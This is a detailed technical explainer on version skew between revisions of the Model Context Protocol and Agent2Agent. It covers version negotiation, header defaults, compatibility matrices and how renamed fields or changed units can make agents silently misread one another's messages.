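# Version skew and changes of meaning across revisions of agent communication protocols

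## What are agent protocols, and what goes wrong when their versions differ?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or handing part of a job to another agent, and ordinary software carries them out. The software the agent contacts often belongs to someone else. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages between them, so that a developer can connect to a service without seeing its code. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

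Both protocols keep changing while people use them. Each published version of a specification is a revision, which MCP names by date and A2A by number. Nobody can make every operator move to a new revision on the same day. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its latest revision in July 2026, it put downloads of its main libraries at close to half a billion a month. Owners of the programs that use these libraries update them on their own schedules or never. As a result, communicating parties can run different versions, which is called version skew. Sometimes this produces an error, and sometimes the message goes through but the receiver acts on a meaning that the sender did not intend.

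### One tool call, line by line

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) defines three roles. A host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor with a model inside it. A client is the connector within the host. A server is a service that offers the model something, mainly tools, which are functions the model can call.

Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling a procedure on another machine by sending text made of named fields. The Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024) page lists three kinds of message: requests, responses, and notifications that expect no reply. Suppose a user asks a chat program for last month's sales, and the model decides to use a database tool with the invented name `run_query`. Under the revision of 28 July 2026 the client would send something like this:

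```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: run_query

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_query",
    "arguments": { "table": "sales", "month": "June", "timeout": 30 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "chat-app", "version": "4.2" }
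    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the brace are HTTP headers. They repeat the revision, the operation and the name of the tool, so that a gateway can route the request without opening its body. In the body, `jsonrpc` gives the version of JSON-RPC itself. The `id` is a label that the server must copy into its response so that the client can match the two. MCP defines the method `tools/call`, and `name` picks out the tool. The author of the tool, on the other hand, chose everything inside `arguments`. The `_meta` block holds the bookkeeping: the revision in use, the optional features the client supports, and the client's own name and version. (The sample request in the project's release post has no revision or capabilities in `_meta`, presumably for brevity, although by the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog every request carries them. A developer who pasted the sample into a client would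 send an incomplete request.)

The Model Context Protocol's *Messages* (2024) page specifies that a server answers a request with the same `id` and either a result or an error. An error includes a numeric code and a message. Since July 2026, a result must also have a `resultType` field, which is "complete" for an ordinary result and "input_required" when the server needs more input to continue.

### Delegating to another agent

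*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that A2A instead assumes the agent at the other end is opaque, meaning the caller can't see its tools, memory or plan. The protocol gives the caller four kinds of object. An agent card is a file at a fixed path on the agent's server that lists the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and how to log in. A message holds text, data or files. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". An artifact is whatever the task produced.

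Under A2A, a planning agent that needs a driving route would fetch a route-finding agent's card, send the agent a message, receive a task in reply and follow the task's state until the route arrives as an artifact. The messages can travel as JSON-RPC, as in MCP, or in two other formats. Internally, the route-finding agent may well call a map service through MCP. A user's request can therefore cross an A2A boundary and then an MCP boundary, and version skew can occur separately at each.

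### The revisions so far

| Revision | What it changed |
|---|---|
| MCP 2024-11-05 | First revision: JSON-RPC messages, with an early HTTP transport for remote servers |
| MCP 2025-03-26 | Added authorization based on OAuth (a standard for granting limited access), a new transport called Streamable HTTP, batches of several messages, and labels that mark a tool as, say, read-only or destructive |
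| MCP 2025-06-18 | Withdrew batches; added structured tool output, questions from server to user (elicitation) and a version header |
| A2A 0.3 (30 July 2025) | Renamed the card's file from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`; added a field for signatures |
| MCP 2025-11-25 | Added experimental tasks for long-running requests and a new way for clients to register |
| A2A 1.0 (12 March 2026) | Replaced the card's single address with a list of interfaces; renamed methods and task states; dropped the `kind` field that labelled each object's type |
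| MCP 2026-07-28 | Removed the opening handshake and the session (state that a server keeps about one client across requests); each request now carries its own revision |

*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) counts the July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the fifth. The protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), last updated in November 2026, gives a target of 30 March 2027 for the next release, which was earlier planned for December.

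A developer who promptly builds on a new feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may find it gone from the core protocol in the next revision. The Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025 lists batching as an addition, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June, twelve weeks later, lists it as removed. Tasks entered MCP as an experiment in November 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog for that revision. Eight months later, in the next revision, the maintainers moved tasks into an optional extension and replaced the call that waited for a result with repeated calls that check whether it is ready.

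Version 1.0 of A2A changed more, at least on paper. Ghumare, who wrote an early guide to the protocol, now says that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including that one, is wrong at the level of individual fields. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's forum, concedes that the structural changes break compatibility with older clients.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) names each revision by the date of the last incompatible change. Under the project's versioning rules, maintainers may keep editing the current revision without renaming it, as long as the edits are compatible. Two developers who both built for "2026-07-28" may therefore have worked from slightly different texts.

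### Specification, SDK and release

The request above gives versions for JSON-RPC (2.0), MCP (2026-07-28) and the chat program (4.2), but not for `run_query`. Versions can differ in the specification, the library that implements it, and the particular tool or agent, but people who say "the version" often mean only that of the specification.

Most developers use an SDK (software development kit), a library that builds and reads protocol messages for them, and each SDK is released on its own schedule. On the day of MCP's July 2026 revision, the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported it, but the Rust SDK supported it only in beta. A2A's SDKs lagged further behind its specification. In the guide's second part, Ghumare dates the stable JavaScript SDK for 1.0 to 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze, and advises developers to plan around that gap because the SDKs for six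 languages are not released at the same time.

An SDK update can break a program even when the protocol hasn't changed. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* reports that the makers of the Java SDK for A2A renamed its packages in a beta. A program that imports the old names stops compiling, although the messages between agents are the same. An SDK can also declare a protocol version that its output doesn't match. According to Quarkus, an earlier alpha of the same SDK declared protocol version 1.0 before the specification was finished, and it had a field named `supportsExtendedAgentCard`. In the final 1.0, the equivalent field is `extendedAgentCard`, in a different part of the card. If the alpha wrote its own field name into the cards it published, an agent built with it would have declared "1.0" but used a field that the final 1.0 does not contain, though perhaps nobody deployed the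 alpha.

The tool or agent also has its own version. The card for A2A's sample "Hello World" agent lists a `version` of 0.0.1 and a `protocol_version` of 1.0. `version` refers to the agent and will change whenever its developer ships new code, while `protocol_version` refers to the specification.

Agreeing on a version of the specification does not determine how a given release of a tool behaves, because the specification does not define what the values inside `arguments` mean. MCP defines where a tool's arguments go in the message and requires the server to publish a schema, a formal description of the fields the tool accepts and their types. A schema can require `timeout` to be a number, but thirty seconds and thirty milliseconds both satisfy that. The unit is specified, if anywhere, in the tool's description or in the code that carries out the call (the handler), and the tool's author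 can change either one without changing the protocol. Results are no more tightly constrained, since under the base rules of 2024 a result can be any JSON object. A2A leaves a similar gap. Ghumare points out that it gives skills no defined semantics, only names, tags and examples, so a caller has to work out from those what the agent will do.

Developers have diverged even in how they use fields that the specification defines. A tool result in MCP may contain both `content`, meant for the model to read, and `structuredContent`, meant for programs. The maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that this has confused server and client developers and "produced diverging implementations". These implementations could differ even if they all declared the same protocol revision.

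### Four outcomes of one mismatch

If release 1 of the database server counted `timeout` in seconds and release 2 counts it in milliseconds, the value of 30 in the request above would change meaning. The developer of the chat program wrote it for release 1 and means half a minute, but release 2 would read it as 30 milliseconds. This would happen even though both sides fully comply with MCP 2026-07-28.

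The call may still work. A query that takes 12 milliseconds finishes within either limit, and the user gets the right figures. Nobody learns that the two sides disagree, and tests that run against a small table will pass every time.

Or it may work with fewer features. For example, the developer of release 2 may have foreseen the confusion and made the server ignore a bare `timeout`, apply a fixed limit of ten seconds and report this in its reply. The user still gets an answer, and the caller can tell from the reply that it has lost only the ability to set its own limit. Without that notice, the result would be worse than a lost feature, because the chat program's developer would keep relying on thirty seconds.

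A loud failure is a mismatch that produces an error one of the parties can see. Release 2 would cause one if its schema set a minimum of 100 for `timeout`, because the server would then reject 30. The November 2025 revision directs servers to return such an error as the result of the tool call, where the model can read it and correct its input. This usually helps, but a model that reads "minimum 100" may well send 100, which passes the check and still gives the query only a tenth of a second.

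Because the schema sets no minimum, the server accepts 30, stops the query after 30 milliseconds and returns whatever rows it has found by then. The result is valid and has the type "complete". The model adds up a fraction of June's sales and gives the user the total. This is a silent misreading, in which the exchange succeeds but the receiver acts on a meaning that the sender did not intend. If the units were reversed, a caller who wanted to give up after 30 milliseconds would wait up to 30 seconds and would probably blame the network. In an intermediate case, the server answers "query timed out". The failure is visible, but the message leads an engineer to check the database when the fault is in the unit.

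All of these outcomes came from the same two releases and, apart from the swapped units, the same number. They differed because of how long the query took and how strictly the server's author had chosen to check the input. It is therefore slightly misleading to call two versions compatible or incompatible without saying for which calls. MCP's maintainers avoided this confusion over units in the July 2026 revision, where the field that sets how long clients may keep a copy of a list is called `ttlMs`, with "Ms" for milliseconds.

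### KQML and its dialects

Software agents misread one another's messages well before language models existed. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme that the US Defense Department's research agency began around 1990. Each message opened with a type, such as `ask-one` for a question or `tell` for a statement, followed by named fields. In *Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) give the example of an agent called joe that asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares. The server replies with a `tell` message containing the price, 14.

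For its first few years, KQML had only an informal, partial account of what its message types meant, and any community of agents could add new types if its members agreed on how to interpret them. By 1999, Labrou and colleagues were describing KQML's "many dialects and variants". Two of the three had worked on the language's semantics, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the disorder.

As part of their repair, Labrou and Finin defined `tell` formally, and the definition implied that an agent could not use it to volunteer information. The paper suggests a new message type, `proactive-tell`, for that purpose. If an older agent's designer had used `tell` for unrequested information, the agent would now be sending messages that were well formed but not allowed under the new definition. Semantic drift is this kind of change, in which a message's form stays valid but its meaning shifts.

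In KQML, joe's message has a safeguard that the `run_query` request lacks, an `:ontology` field naming the vocabulary that defines its terms. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work of interpretation moved gradually over three decades from the agent platform to annotated data and finally to the language model. In MCP, the model therefore reads a tool's description and infers what `timeout` means. But joe's message does not name a dialect of KQML, and the `run_query` request does not name a release of the tool, so the receiver of either can only apply the meaning built into its own code.

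## How do two systems agree on a version, and when does that agreement fail?

MCP has had two methods for a client and a server to agree on a revision of the protocol. Through the November 2025 revision, they agreed once, at the start of a connection. Since July 2026, the client names a revision in every request, and the server accepts or refuses each request separately. Both methods are still in use, so a client may first have to find out which one a server uses.

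### Proposal and counter-offer

The older method is a handshake. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a client opens the connection with an `initialize` request, which contains one revision, the optional features the client supports and the client's name:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
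    "capabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} } },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "chat-app", "version": "4.1" }
  }
}
```

The client must name a revision it supports, and should name its latest. If the server supports that revision, it must repeat it in the response. Otherwise, the server must answer with a revision it does support, preferably its latest. A database server whose developer stopped at the June revision would answer `"protocolVersion": "2025-06-18"`. If the chat program also supports that revision, it sends a `notifications/initialized` notification, and both sides follow the June rules until the connection closes. If it doesn't support that revision, it should disconnect.

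The client sends only one revision, but this is usually enough. Suppose the client supports every revision from c₁ to c₂ and the server supports every revision from s₁ to s₂. The client proposes c₂. If c₂ lies between s₁ and s₂, the server accepts it, and it is the newest revision they share. If c₂ is later than s₂, the server offers s₂, which the client can accept if the two ranges overlap. If c₂ is earlier than s₁, they share no revision. As long as neither range has a gap, one exchange finds the newest shared revision if there is one.

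Agreement can fail when one side doesn't support a revision that falls between two it does support. Say a client supports the March and November 2025 revisions, and a server supports March and June. The client proposes November, the server offers June, and the client disconnects, although both support March. The client could reconnect and propose March, but the rules don't specify that step. Such gaps are probably rare, since a library that adds a revision has little reason to drop one from the middle.

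Servers can also decline a requested revision in two ways. The rules call for a counter-offer, but a sample on the same *Lifecycle* page shows a client asking for "1.0.0" and getting an error with a list of supported revisions. MCP's official PHP SDK uses both, according to its *Protocol versions* documentation. It makes a counter-offer if the client names an unknown revision, and returns an error only if the revision is missing or isn't text. A client that asks for 2026-07-28 through `initialize` also gets a counter-offer of 2025-11-25. The PHP server supports the July revision, but that revision has no handshake, so accepting it here would leave the two sides with a connection neither could use.

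### The version header and its default

When the server runs on the user's own machine, the client usually starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages through its standard input and output, a transport called stdio. One process handles the whole connection. A remote server instead receives separate HTTP requests, which different machines may handle, so the machine that receives a later request may have no record of the handshake. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June 2025 introduced a requirement that would help with this. After the handshake, an HTTP client must repeat the agreed revision in an `MCP-Protocol-Version` header.

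Clients from before June 2025 don't send the MCP-Protocol-Version header. In *Default missing MCP-Protocol-Version to 2025-03-26 in StreamableHTTPTransport*, the project member koic (2026) quotes the November 2025 revision's rule for handling them. A server that doesn't receive the header and can't identify the revision another way, such as from the handshake, should assume 2025-03-26. This seems sound because Streamable HTTP, the transport here, dates from March 2025 and the header from the next revision, so a client that follows the rules and omits the header can only be on the March revision.

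The default fails when a client breaks the rules. Suppose a client agrees on 2025-11-25 in the handshake, but a bug makes it omit the header from a later request. A server that keeps a session can look up the agreed version. But the PHP SDK has sessions off by default over HTTP, and without a session it relies on each request's header. A server that does this and applies the default would handle the request under the March 2025 rules. It might then leave out structured output, which MCP didn't add until June, and a program that reads that field would find nothing there and get no error.

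SDK developers took a while to settle on the default. In December 2025, KKonstantinov (2025) proposed changing it in the TypeScript SDK. A reviewer objected that this would deviate from the specification, which would have to change first. The SDK that koic changed had only implemented the separate duty to reject invalid values until the project merged koic's change in June 2026.

The default can also give clients that declare no revision an advantage over clients that declare theirs correctly. The code of one MCP gateway, published by the directory Glama, lists three supported revisions, the newest being 2025-06-18. Its stated rules are to assume 2025-03-26 when the header is missing and to answer an unsupported revision with HTTP status 400, "Bad Request". The gateway would therefore refuse a client that correctly declares 2025-11-25 but serve one that declares nothing.

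In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers narrowed the default for requests without a version header. Under *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that still supports clients from before June 2025 may continue to treat such a request as using version 2025-03-26. Every other server must reject it.

### Two dates in one header

In January 2026 the GitHub user ketema reported in *Discussion*, issue 1861 of MCP's Python SDK, that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini had all sent a header listing two revisions: `2025-11-25, 2025-06-18`. The Python SDK treated this as the name of a single, unrecognized revision and returned a 400 error. The error message quoted the whole string as the problem, then listed the supported revisions, which included both.

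The failure came just after the handshake succeeded. In the captured traffic, the client proposed version 2025-11-25 in `initialize`, and the server answered but then rejected the client's next message, `notifications/initialized`. To a user, the connection seems to work and then immediately break.

According to ketema, the header can be read in two ways. It could be an offer, like the header in which a browser lists the languages its user reads for the server to choose from, or a record of a choice the two sides have already made. The specification's wording, "the one negotiated during initialization", favours the second reading. But if three major clients really do send a list, a server that refuses lists will lose a lot of users, whichever reading is right. The issue gives several possible remedies: a clearer specification, servers that parse the list, clients that send only the agreed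 revision, or the first two together.

The reporter's setup could also have produced the two dates in the capture. The first request already has a version header of 2025-06-18, although its body proposes 2025-11-25. If something in the setup, such as a proxy or a configured header, added 2025-06-18 to every request, the client would have added its own header alongside it after the handshake. HTTP software commonly merges two headers of the same name into one, with a comma between the values. This would explain why three companies' clients all produced the same two dates in the same order. The issue doesn't establish the cause, and it contains one developer's observations from one setup, so it is weak evidence that the three companies misread the specification.

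Either way, the mismatch was loud, and the error message was the confusing part.

### A version in every request

The Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* page defines terms for revisions before and after the July 2026 change. Revisions up to 2025-11-25, which use a handshake, are "legacy", and those from 2026-07-28 onward are "modern". A program that supports both is "dual-era".

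A modern client starts work without negotiating first. If the server doesn't implement the revision that a request names in `_meta`, it must return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` (code -32022). The error repeats the requested revision and lists those the server supports, which for a dual-era server might be 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. The client should choose a revision it supports from the list and try again, or tell the user if there is none. Because the server sends its whole list, a gap in either side's range no longer matters, at least among modern revisions (so far, only one exists). But the client can't switch to an entry such as 2025-11-25 by changing the date and resending the request, because that revision requires a handshake first.

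A client that wants the list of supported revisions in advance can send a `server/discover` request, which every modern server must support. In the sample on the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) page, the server answers with the revisions it supports, its optional features and permission to cache the answer for an hour. If the operator drops the revision the client is using within that hour, the client's next request fails with the error above and the client picks another revision, so the outdated list adds one extra exchange.

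The answer should also include `serverInfo`, the name and version of the server's software. This is the only field that might identify the tool's release, which is roughly what the chat program would need to work out whether `timeout` means seconds or milliseconds. However, `serverInfo` is meant for display and debugging, and the same page advises clients not to change their behaviour because of it, since the server reports it and the protocol doesn't verify it.

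Over HTTP, the server must reject a request whose header and body name different revisions. This rule would have stopped ketema's first request, which the server processed even though the header and body disagreed. The rule also matters for gateways, because a gateway may use the `Mcp-Name` header to decide whether a caller can use a tool, while the server runs the tool named in the body. Legacy rules don't require the server to compare the two names, so the Model Context Protocol transport page advises gateways that enforce policy this way to reject requests whose version header is old or missing.

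A dual-era server also has to decide which rules apply to each request, and a small mistake by the client can lead it to choose the wrong ones. In *mcp spec compliance*, the database company pgEdge describes a client that means to send a modern request but omits the revision from the body or misspells the key. A server that checks only the body would serve this request under legacy rules. pgEdge's server therefore also checks the header, where a value of 2026-07-28 is enough to mark the request as modern.

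### Which combinations work

The specification includes a matrix of client and server types. In short form, it looks like this:

| | Modern server | Legacy server | Dual-era server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern client | Works; after a version error, the client retries | Fails, though the server may run the request under legacy rules | Works |
| Dual-era client | Works; the client stays modern | Works; the client falls back to `initialize` | Works |
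| Legacy client | Fails, and the client has no way forward | Works under legacy rules | Works; the server answers `initialize` |

The Model Context Protocol page presents its list of client and server combinations as complete, but the list has only seven of the nine. It omits the pairings of a dual-era server with a modern client and with a dual-era client. Both should work, because a dual-era server treats any request with modern metadata as modern.

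### When a legacy server runs a modern request

Most legacy servers that receive a modern request will return an error or not respond, but the danger is that some may carry it out. The method `tools/call` has the same name in legacy and modern versions, and the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page warns that some legacy servers don't check whether `initialize` came first.

Suppose a modern client sends the `run_query` request to such a server. The server supports the method and finds the tool name and arguments in the usual places. It ignores the unfamiliar keys in `_meta`, runs the query and returns a legacy result, which has no `resultType`. A client that accepts a response without that field gets the right figures, and nobody notices that the two sides followed different rules. A client that requires the field reports an error, but the tool has already run. This is harmless for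 a query, but if the tool sends a payment, a user who sees the error and tries again may pay twice.

This is more likely on stdio, which has no headers, than over HTTP. A legacy HTTP server from June 2025 or later should refuse the request, because the header specifies a revision it doesn't support. A server from March 2025 has no rule about the header and may well ignore it.

Sending `server/discover` first removes the ambiguity because legacy revisions don't define that method. A legacy server can't process the probe as ordinary work, so a modern client gets a clean failure before any tool runs. The specification recommends the probe on stdio even for clients that support only modern revisions and can't fall back to a legacy one.

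A developer can easily turn this protection off in the Python SDK by pinning a client to 2026-07-28. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* page for Python, the pinned client sends neither a probe nor a handshake and doesn't check that the server supports the revision, so its first message could be the payment. The TypeScript SDK has a setting with the same name, but according to its own *Protocol versions* page, a pinned client still sends the probe and refuses to connect if the server doesn't offer the pinned revision. A developer who knows one SDK could reasonably misunderstand what pinning does in the other.

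### When a legacy client meets a modern server

A legacy client opens with `initialize`, which modern revisions don't have. On stdio, a server that supports only modern revisions returns an error, and the server's developer can choose the error code. Over HTTP, the server returns status 400 because the required headers are missing. A client on the oldest HTTP transport, from 2024, fails earlier, at its opening GET request.

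The client predates the modern method, so nothing in the reply can help it continue. The official Model Context Protocol page describes the client as having "no fall-forward mechanism". It still calls for modern-only servers to name their supported revisions in the error, since that message may be the only explanation the client can show its user. A person who reads "supported: 2026-07-28" can at least tell that the client needs an update.

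Updating the SDK may not be enough, though. Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK supports the July revision, but a client still performs the 2025 handshake unless its developer opts in to the new method, according to the Model Context Protocol's guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. A client with the default settings could therefore fail to connect to a modern-only server. Python and PHP clients, by contrast, probe by default.

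Cautious server defaults make this less common. The PHP SDK's ordinary server and the TypeScript SDK's new HTTP entry point both accept clients from both eras, and operators have to opt in to rejecting legacy clients. But a TypeScript developer who still attaches a server to the stdio transport by hand gets a legacy-only server, even after the update.

### How a client guesses a server's era

Dual-era clients work with every kind of server in the matrix, provided they identify the server correctly. They have to infer this from the reply to a probe, because a legacy server can't announce that it is one. The Model Context Protocol documentation for PHP sets out what its client does:

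| Reply to `server/discover` | What the PHP client does |
|---|---|
| A result listing a modern revision it supports | Continues on that revision |
| A result listing only legacy revisions | Falls back to `initialize` |
| A version error listing a modern revision it supports | Repeats the probe with that revision |
| A version error listing only legacy revisions | Falls back to `initialize` |
| A version error listing nothing it supports | Gives up |
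| An HTTP redirect, a 401 or 403 status, or a successful reply that is too large | Gives up |
| Any other error, an HTTP refusal without an error body, or no answer in time | Falls back to `initialize` |

A client can learn much about a server's era only from a reply that contains a result or a version error. The last row covers everything from a legacy server that doesn't recognize the method to a modern one that is malfunctioning. The specification requires clients to use a rule this broad. The maintainers widened it in a commit titled *docs(spec): consolidate back-compat rule and broaden stdio fallback*, because a legacy server doesn't have to return "method not found", or anything at all, when an unknown request arrives before `initialize`.

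The table also departs from the specification on when to fall back to `initialize`. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for stdio, a client that receives a version error is to treat the server as modern and not fall back. The PHP client does fall back if the error lists only legacy revisions. This seems sensible, since the client has no other way to use those revisions. A client that followed the rule literally would give up on the same server.

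A server that does not answer the probe is harder to interpret. On stdio, the PHP and TypeScript clients both treat it as legacy. Over HTTP, the PHP client falls back to `initialize`, while the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript treats silence as an outage, and the client reports a timeout. The clients also differ when a stdio server exits on receiving the probe. The TypeScript client treats the server as legacy, but the PHP client gives up, on the reasoning that "an outage is not an answer about the era".

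The difference over exits affects real servers. According to the TypeScript documentation, servers built on MCP's official Rust SDK exit if any request arrives before `initialize`. If both pages are accurate, a PHP client with default settings can't connect to a legacy Rust server on stdio, even though both support revision 2025-11-25. The PHP developer can avoid this by naming a legacy revision in the client's settings, which skips the probe.

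Either client can misidentify a slow server. Suppose a dual-era server on stdio takes longer to start than the client's timeout. The client then treats the server as legacy and sends `initialize`, but the unanswered probe is still ahead of that message in the server's input. In the PHP SDK, the client's first request determines the era of a stdio connection. If the server counts the probe as that request, it will treat the connection as modern and may refuse the handshake. The connection would then fail even though both programs support both eras.

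The commit that widened the fallback rule addressed this by having the client restart the server process before sending `initialize`, but the published stdio page doesn't include that step. The TypeScript SDK achieves much the same by sending the probe to a separate, short-lived copy of the server and then starting the real one with a clean input. This requires an extra process for each connection, and the client still waits out the full timeout if a legacy server doesn't respond, so the documentation advises against automatic probing in command-line tools that start a server for every call.

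Over HTTP, a modern server and a legacy server may both answer a bad request with status 400, so the client can tell them apart only by the response body. If a proxy replaces error bodies with its own page, the client can't tell which kind of server it reached and falls back to the legacy handshake. A modern-only server will refuse that handshake, and the user will see an error about an old protocol even if the original problem was, say, a missing header. A dual-era server will accept it, and the two will work under the 2025 rules without any error. Both sides know which revision they're using, so they interpret messages correctly, but they lose the newer features, perhaps without anyone noticing.

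Such a downgrade can last a long time if the client remembers it. Under the specification, clients should keep their conclusion about a server while its process runs, or for its web address. They may also store it across restarts, and should probe again if it "later fails". If the operator goes back to an older server, a stored "modern" result fails at the first request, which prompts a new probe. But if the operator upgrades to a dual-era server, a stored "legacy" result keeps working because that server still answers `initialize`, so the client goes on using the 2025 rules indefinitely. The TypeScript documentation describes this problem and leaves developers to set an expiry date on stored "legacy" results.

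Probes can also distort counts of who has upgraded. A dual-era client's probe has modern metadata even if the client then falls back to the legacy protocol, so an operator who counts requests with modern metadata will include some legacy connections.

### A2A's missing header

In A2A, the client chooses the protocol version without a handshake. As Ghumare explains, the agent's card lists its interfaces in order of preference, each with a protocol version, and the client uses the first one it supports. It must then send an `A2A-Version: 1.0` header with every request. If the header is missing, the agent treats the request as version 0.3, not the latest.

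This default follows the same logic as MCP's default of 2025-03-26. According to a code comment in a Rust library, Docs.rs' *turul-a2a 0.1.3*, the 0.3 SDK doesn't send the header, so a server that assumed the latest version would misread every client that uses that SDK. The default causes problems for developers of new clients who forget the header, and many will assume that leaving out a version gets them the newest one.

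Implementations handle a missing header differently. The tests in another Rust library, Docs.rs' *adk-server 0.8.4*, expect version 0.3 when the header is missing or empty. The messaging service Clix also assumes 0.3, and its *Version Compatibility* page warns developers about this. But turul-a2a rejects the request unless the developer has built the library with a compatibility option. A new client that omits the header may therefore get 0.3 behaviour from one agent and an error from another.

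A client that supports only 0.3 gets a `VersionNotSupportedError` when it contacts a 1.0-only agent. As in MCP, the old client can't fix this itself. The agent's operator has to add a 0.3 interface to the card and switch on the SDK's compatibility setting. The sample card that Ghumare reproduces lists a 0.3 interface for all three message formats. Its JSON-RPC interfaces for 1.0 and 0.3 share one address, so the agent can't tell a request's version from the address.

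If a 1.0 client omits the header at that address, it will probably get an error, because A2A renamed its methods. Clix's published mapping gives the call that sends a message as `SendMessage` in 1.0 and `message/send` in 0.3, so a server applying the 0.3 rules has no method called `SendMessage`. MCP kept `tools/call` in every revision, which saves developers some work but lets a legacy server run a modern request.

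## How can a field or code keep its place and change its meaning?

An old program that receives a renamed method, such as A2A's `SendMessage`, returns an error. A change inside a message is harder to notice, because the receiver may find a familiar field in its usual place and read it by the old rules. The latest revisions of A2A and MCP renamed values, replaced the field that marks an object's type, gave a meaning to a missing field, widened the range of values a field can hold, and reassigned error codes. How an old program handles a changed message depends on both the change and the program's parser, the code that turns incoming text into data.

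### One A2A reply before and after version 1.0

Suppose a planning agent asks a route-finding agent for a route from Leeds to York, and the work takes a while. Under A2A 0.3, the reply to `message/send` would look like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "kind": "task",
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "trip-2",
    "status": { "state": "working" },
    "history": [{
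      "kind": "message",
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "role": "user",
      "parts": [{ "kind": "text", "text": "Route from Leeds to York" }]
    }]
  }
}
```

Under 1.0, the planning agent calls `SendMessage` and gets this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "task-7",
      "contextId": "trip-2",
      "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" },
      "history": [{
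        "messageId": "msg-1",
        "role": "ROLE_USER",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Route from Leeds to York" }]
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

Without `kind`, a 1.0 reader infers an object's type from which field is present, so an object under `task` is a task and a part with a `text` field is text. Ghumare attributes both this and the new state names to the maintainers' decision to redefine all of A2A's objects in Protocol Buffers, Google's language for describing data structures, and adopt its standard JSON form. That is why "working" became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* marks renaming the values as a breaking change, although the state itself is the same under either name.

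The official Python client for 0.3 fails before it reaches any of this. In the tests in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, the client fetched a 1.0 server's agent card, but its parser rejected it because the required `url` field had moved into the list of interfaces. With the server's compatibility setting on, the same client received a reply. The test agent only returned a greeting as a plain message and never created a task, so the tests don't show whether the compatibility code translates task states correctly.

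A client with a hand-written parser may get further but never recognize that the task is finished. This happens if its developer has updated the method name and the place where it looks for the task, but the client still compares the state with "completed". When the route is ready, the agent reports `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. The comparison fails, and the client keeps asking for a route it could already have fetched, while to the user the agent just seems slow.

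Dropping `kind` affects old and new readers differently. A 1.0 reader can read a text part from 0.3 if it ignores the extra field, because `text` is in the same place in both versions. But a 0.3 reader that receives a 1.0 part finds no `kind`. If it requires that field, it raises an error. If it skips parts of unknown kind, it passes on an empty message, and the model that receives the message may well reply to it.

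### Reject, ignore or substitute a default

A parser can reject something unfamiliar, ignore it, or replace it with a default. The Model Context Protocol migration guide for TypeScript describes an SDK that does all three, depending on the field.

On a modern connection, the SDK rejects any result with an unknown `resultType` and reports the value it found, so the mismatch is easy to notice. But strict parsers also reject harmless additions. For example, the SDK's own schema for an empty result doesn't allow a `resultType` field, so a developer who applies that schema to raw messages has to remove the field first.

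On a legacy connection, the SDK strips `resultType` and checks the rest of the result, which is reasonable because legacy revisions don't define the field. Ignoring a field is riskier when the sender relies on it. In Clix's older version of A2A, for example, a client pages through tasks with `limit` and `offset`, while the newer version uses `pageSize` and `pageToken`. A half-updated client might call the new method, `ListTasks`, but still send `offset: 50`. If the server ignored `offset`, it would return the first page again, and the client would keep collecting the same tasks and never reach the rest.

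When a server's caching instructions are missing or malformed, the SDK substitutes the most cautious values, a lifetime of zero and a private copy, so at worst the client makes some extra requests. A less cautious default could stall a task. If an A2A client treated every unknown task state as "working" and the agent stopped to wait for authorization, a state that 1.0 calls `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, the client would assume that the agent was still busy, and each would wait for the other.

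### Two dialects of A2A 1.0

Clix's documentation describes a version of A2A that mixes 0.3 and 1.0. It tells developers to send `A2A-Version: 1.0`, and its "V1" has the new method names and no `kind` field. However, roles are still `user` and `agent`, and task states are still lower-case strings such as `working` and `completed`. This doesn't look like a typo, since the page states that these strings are the same in both versions.

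The official definition of A2A 1.0 instead uses `ROLE_USER` and `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. These values come from the JSON form of the Protocol Buffers file, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes its normative source. As documented, Clix's V1 therefore combines the structure of 1.0 with the vocabulary of 0.3. The documentation could be wrong about the service, but a developer could check this with a single request.

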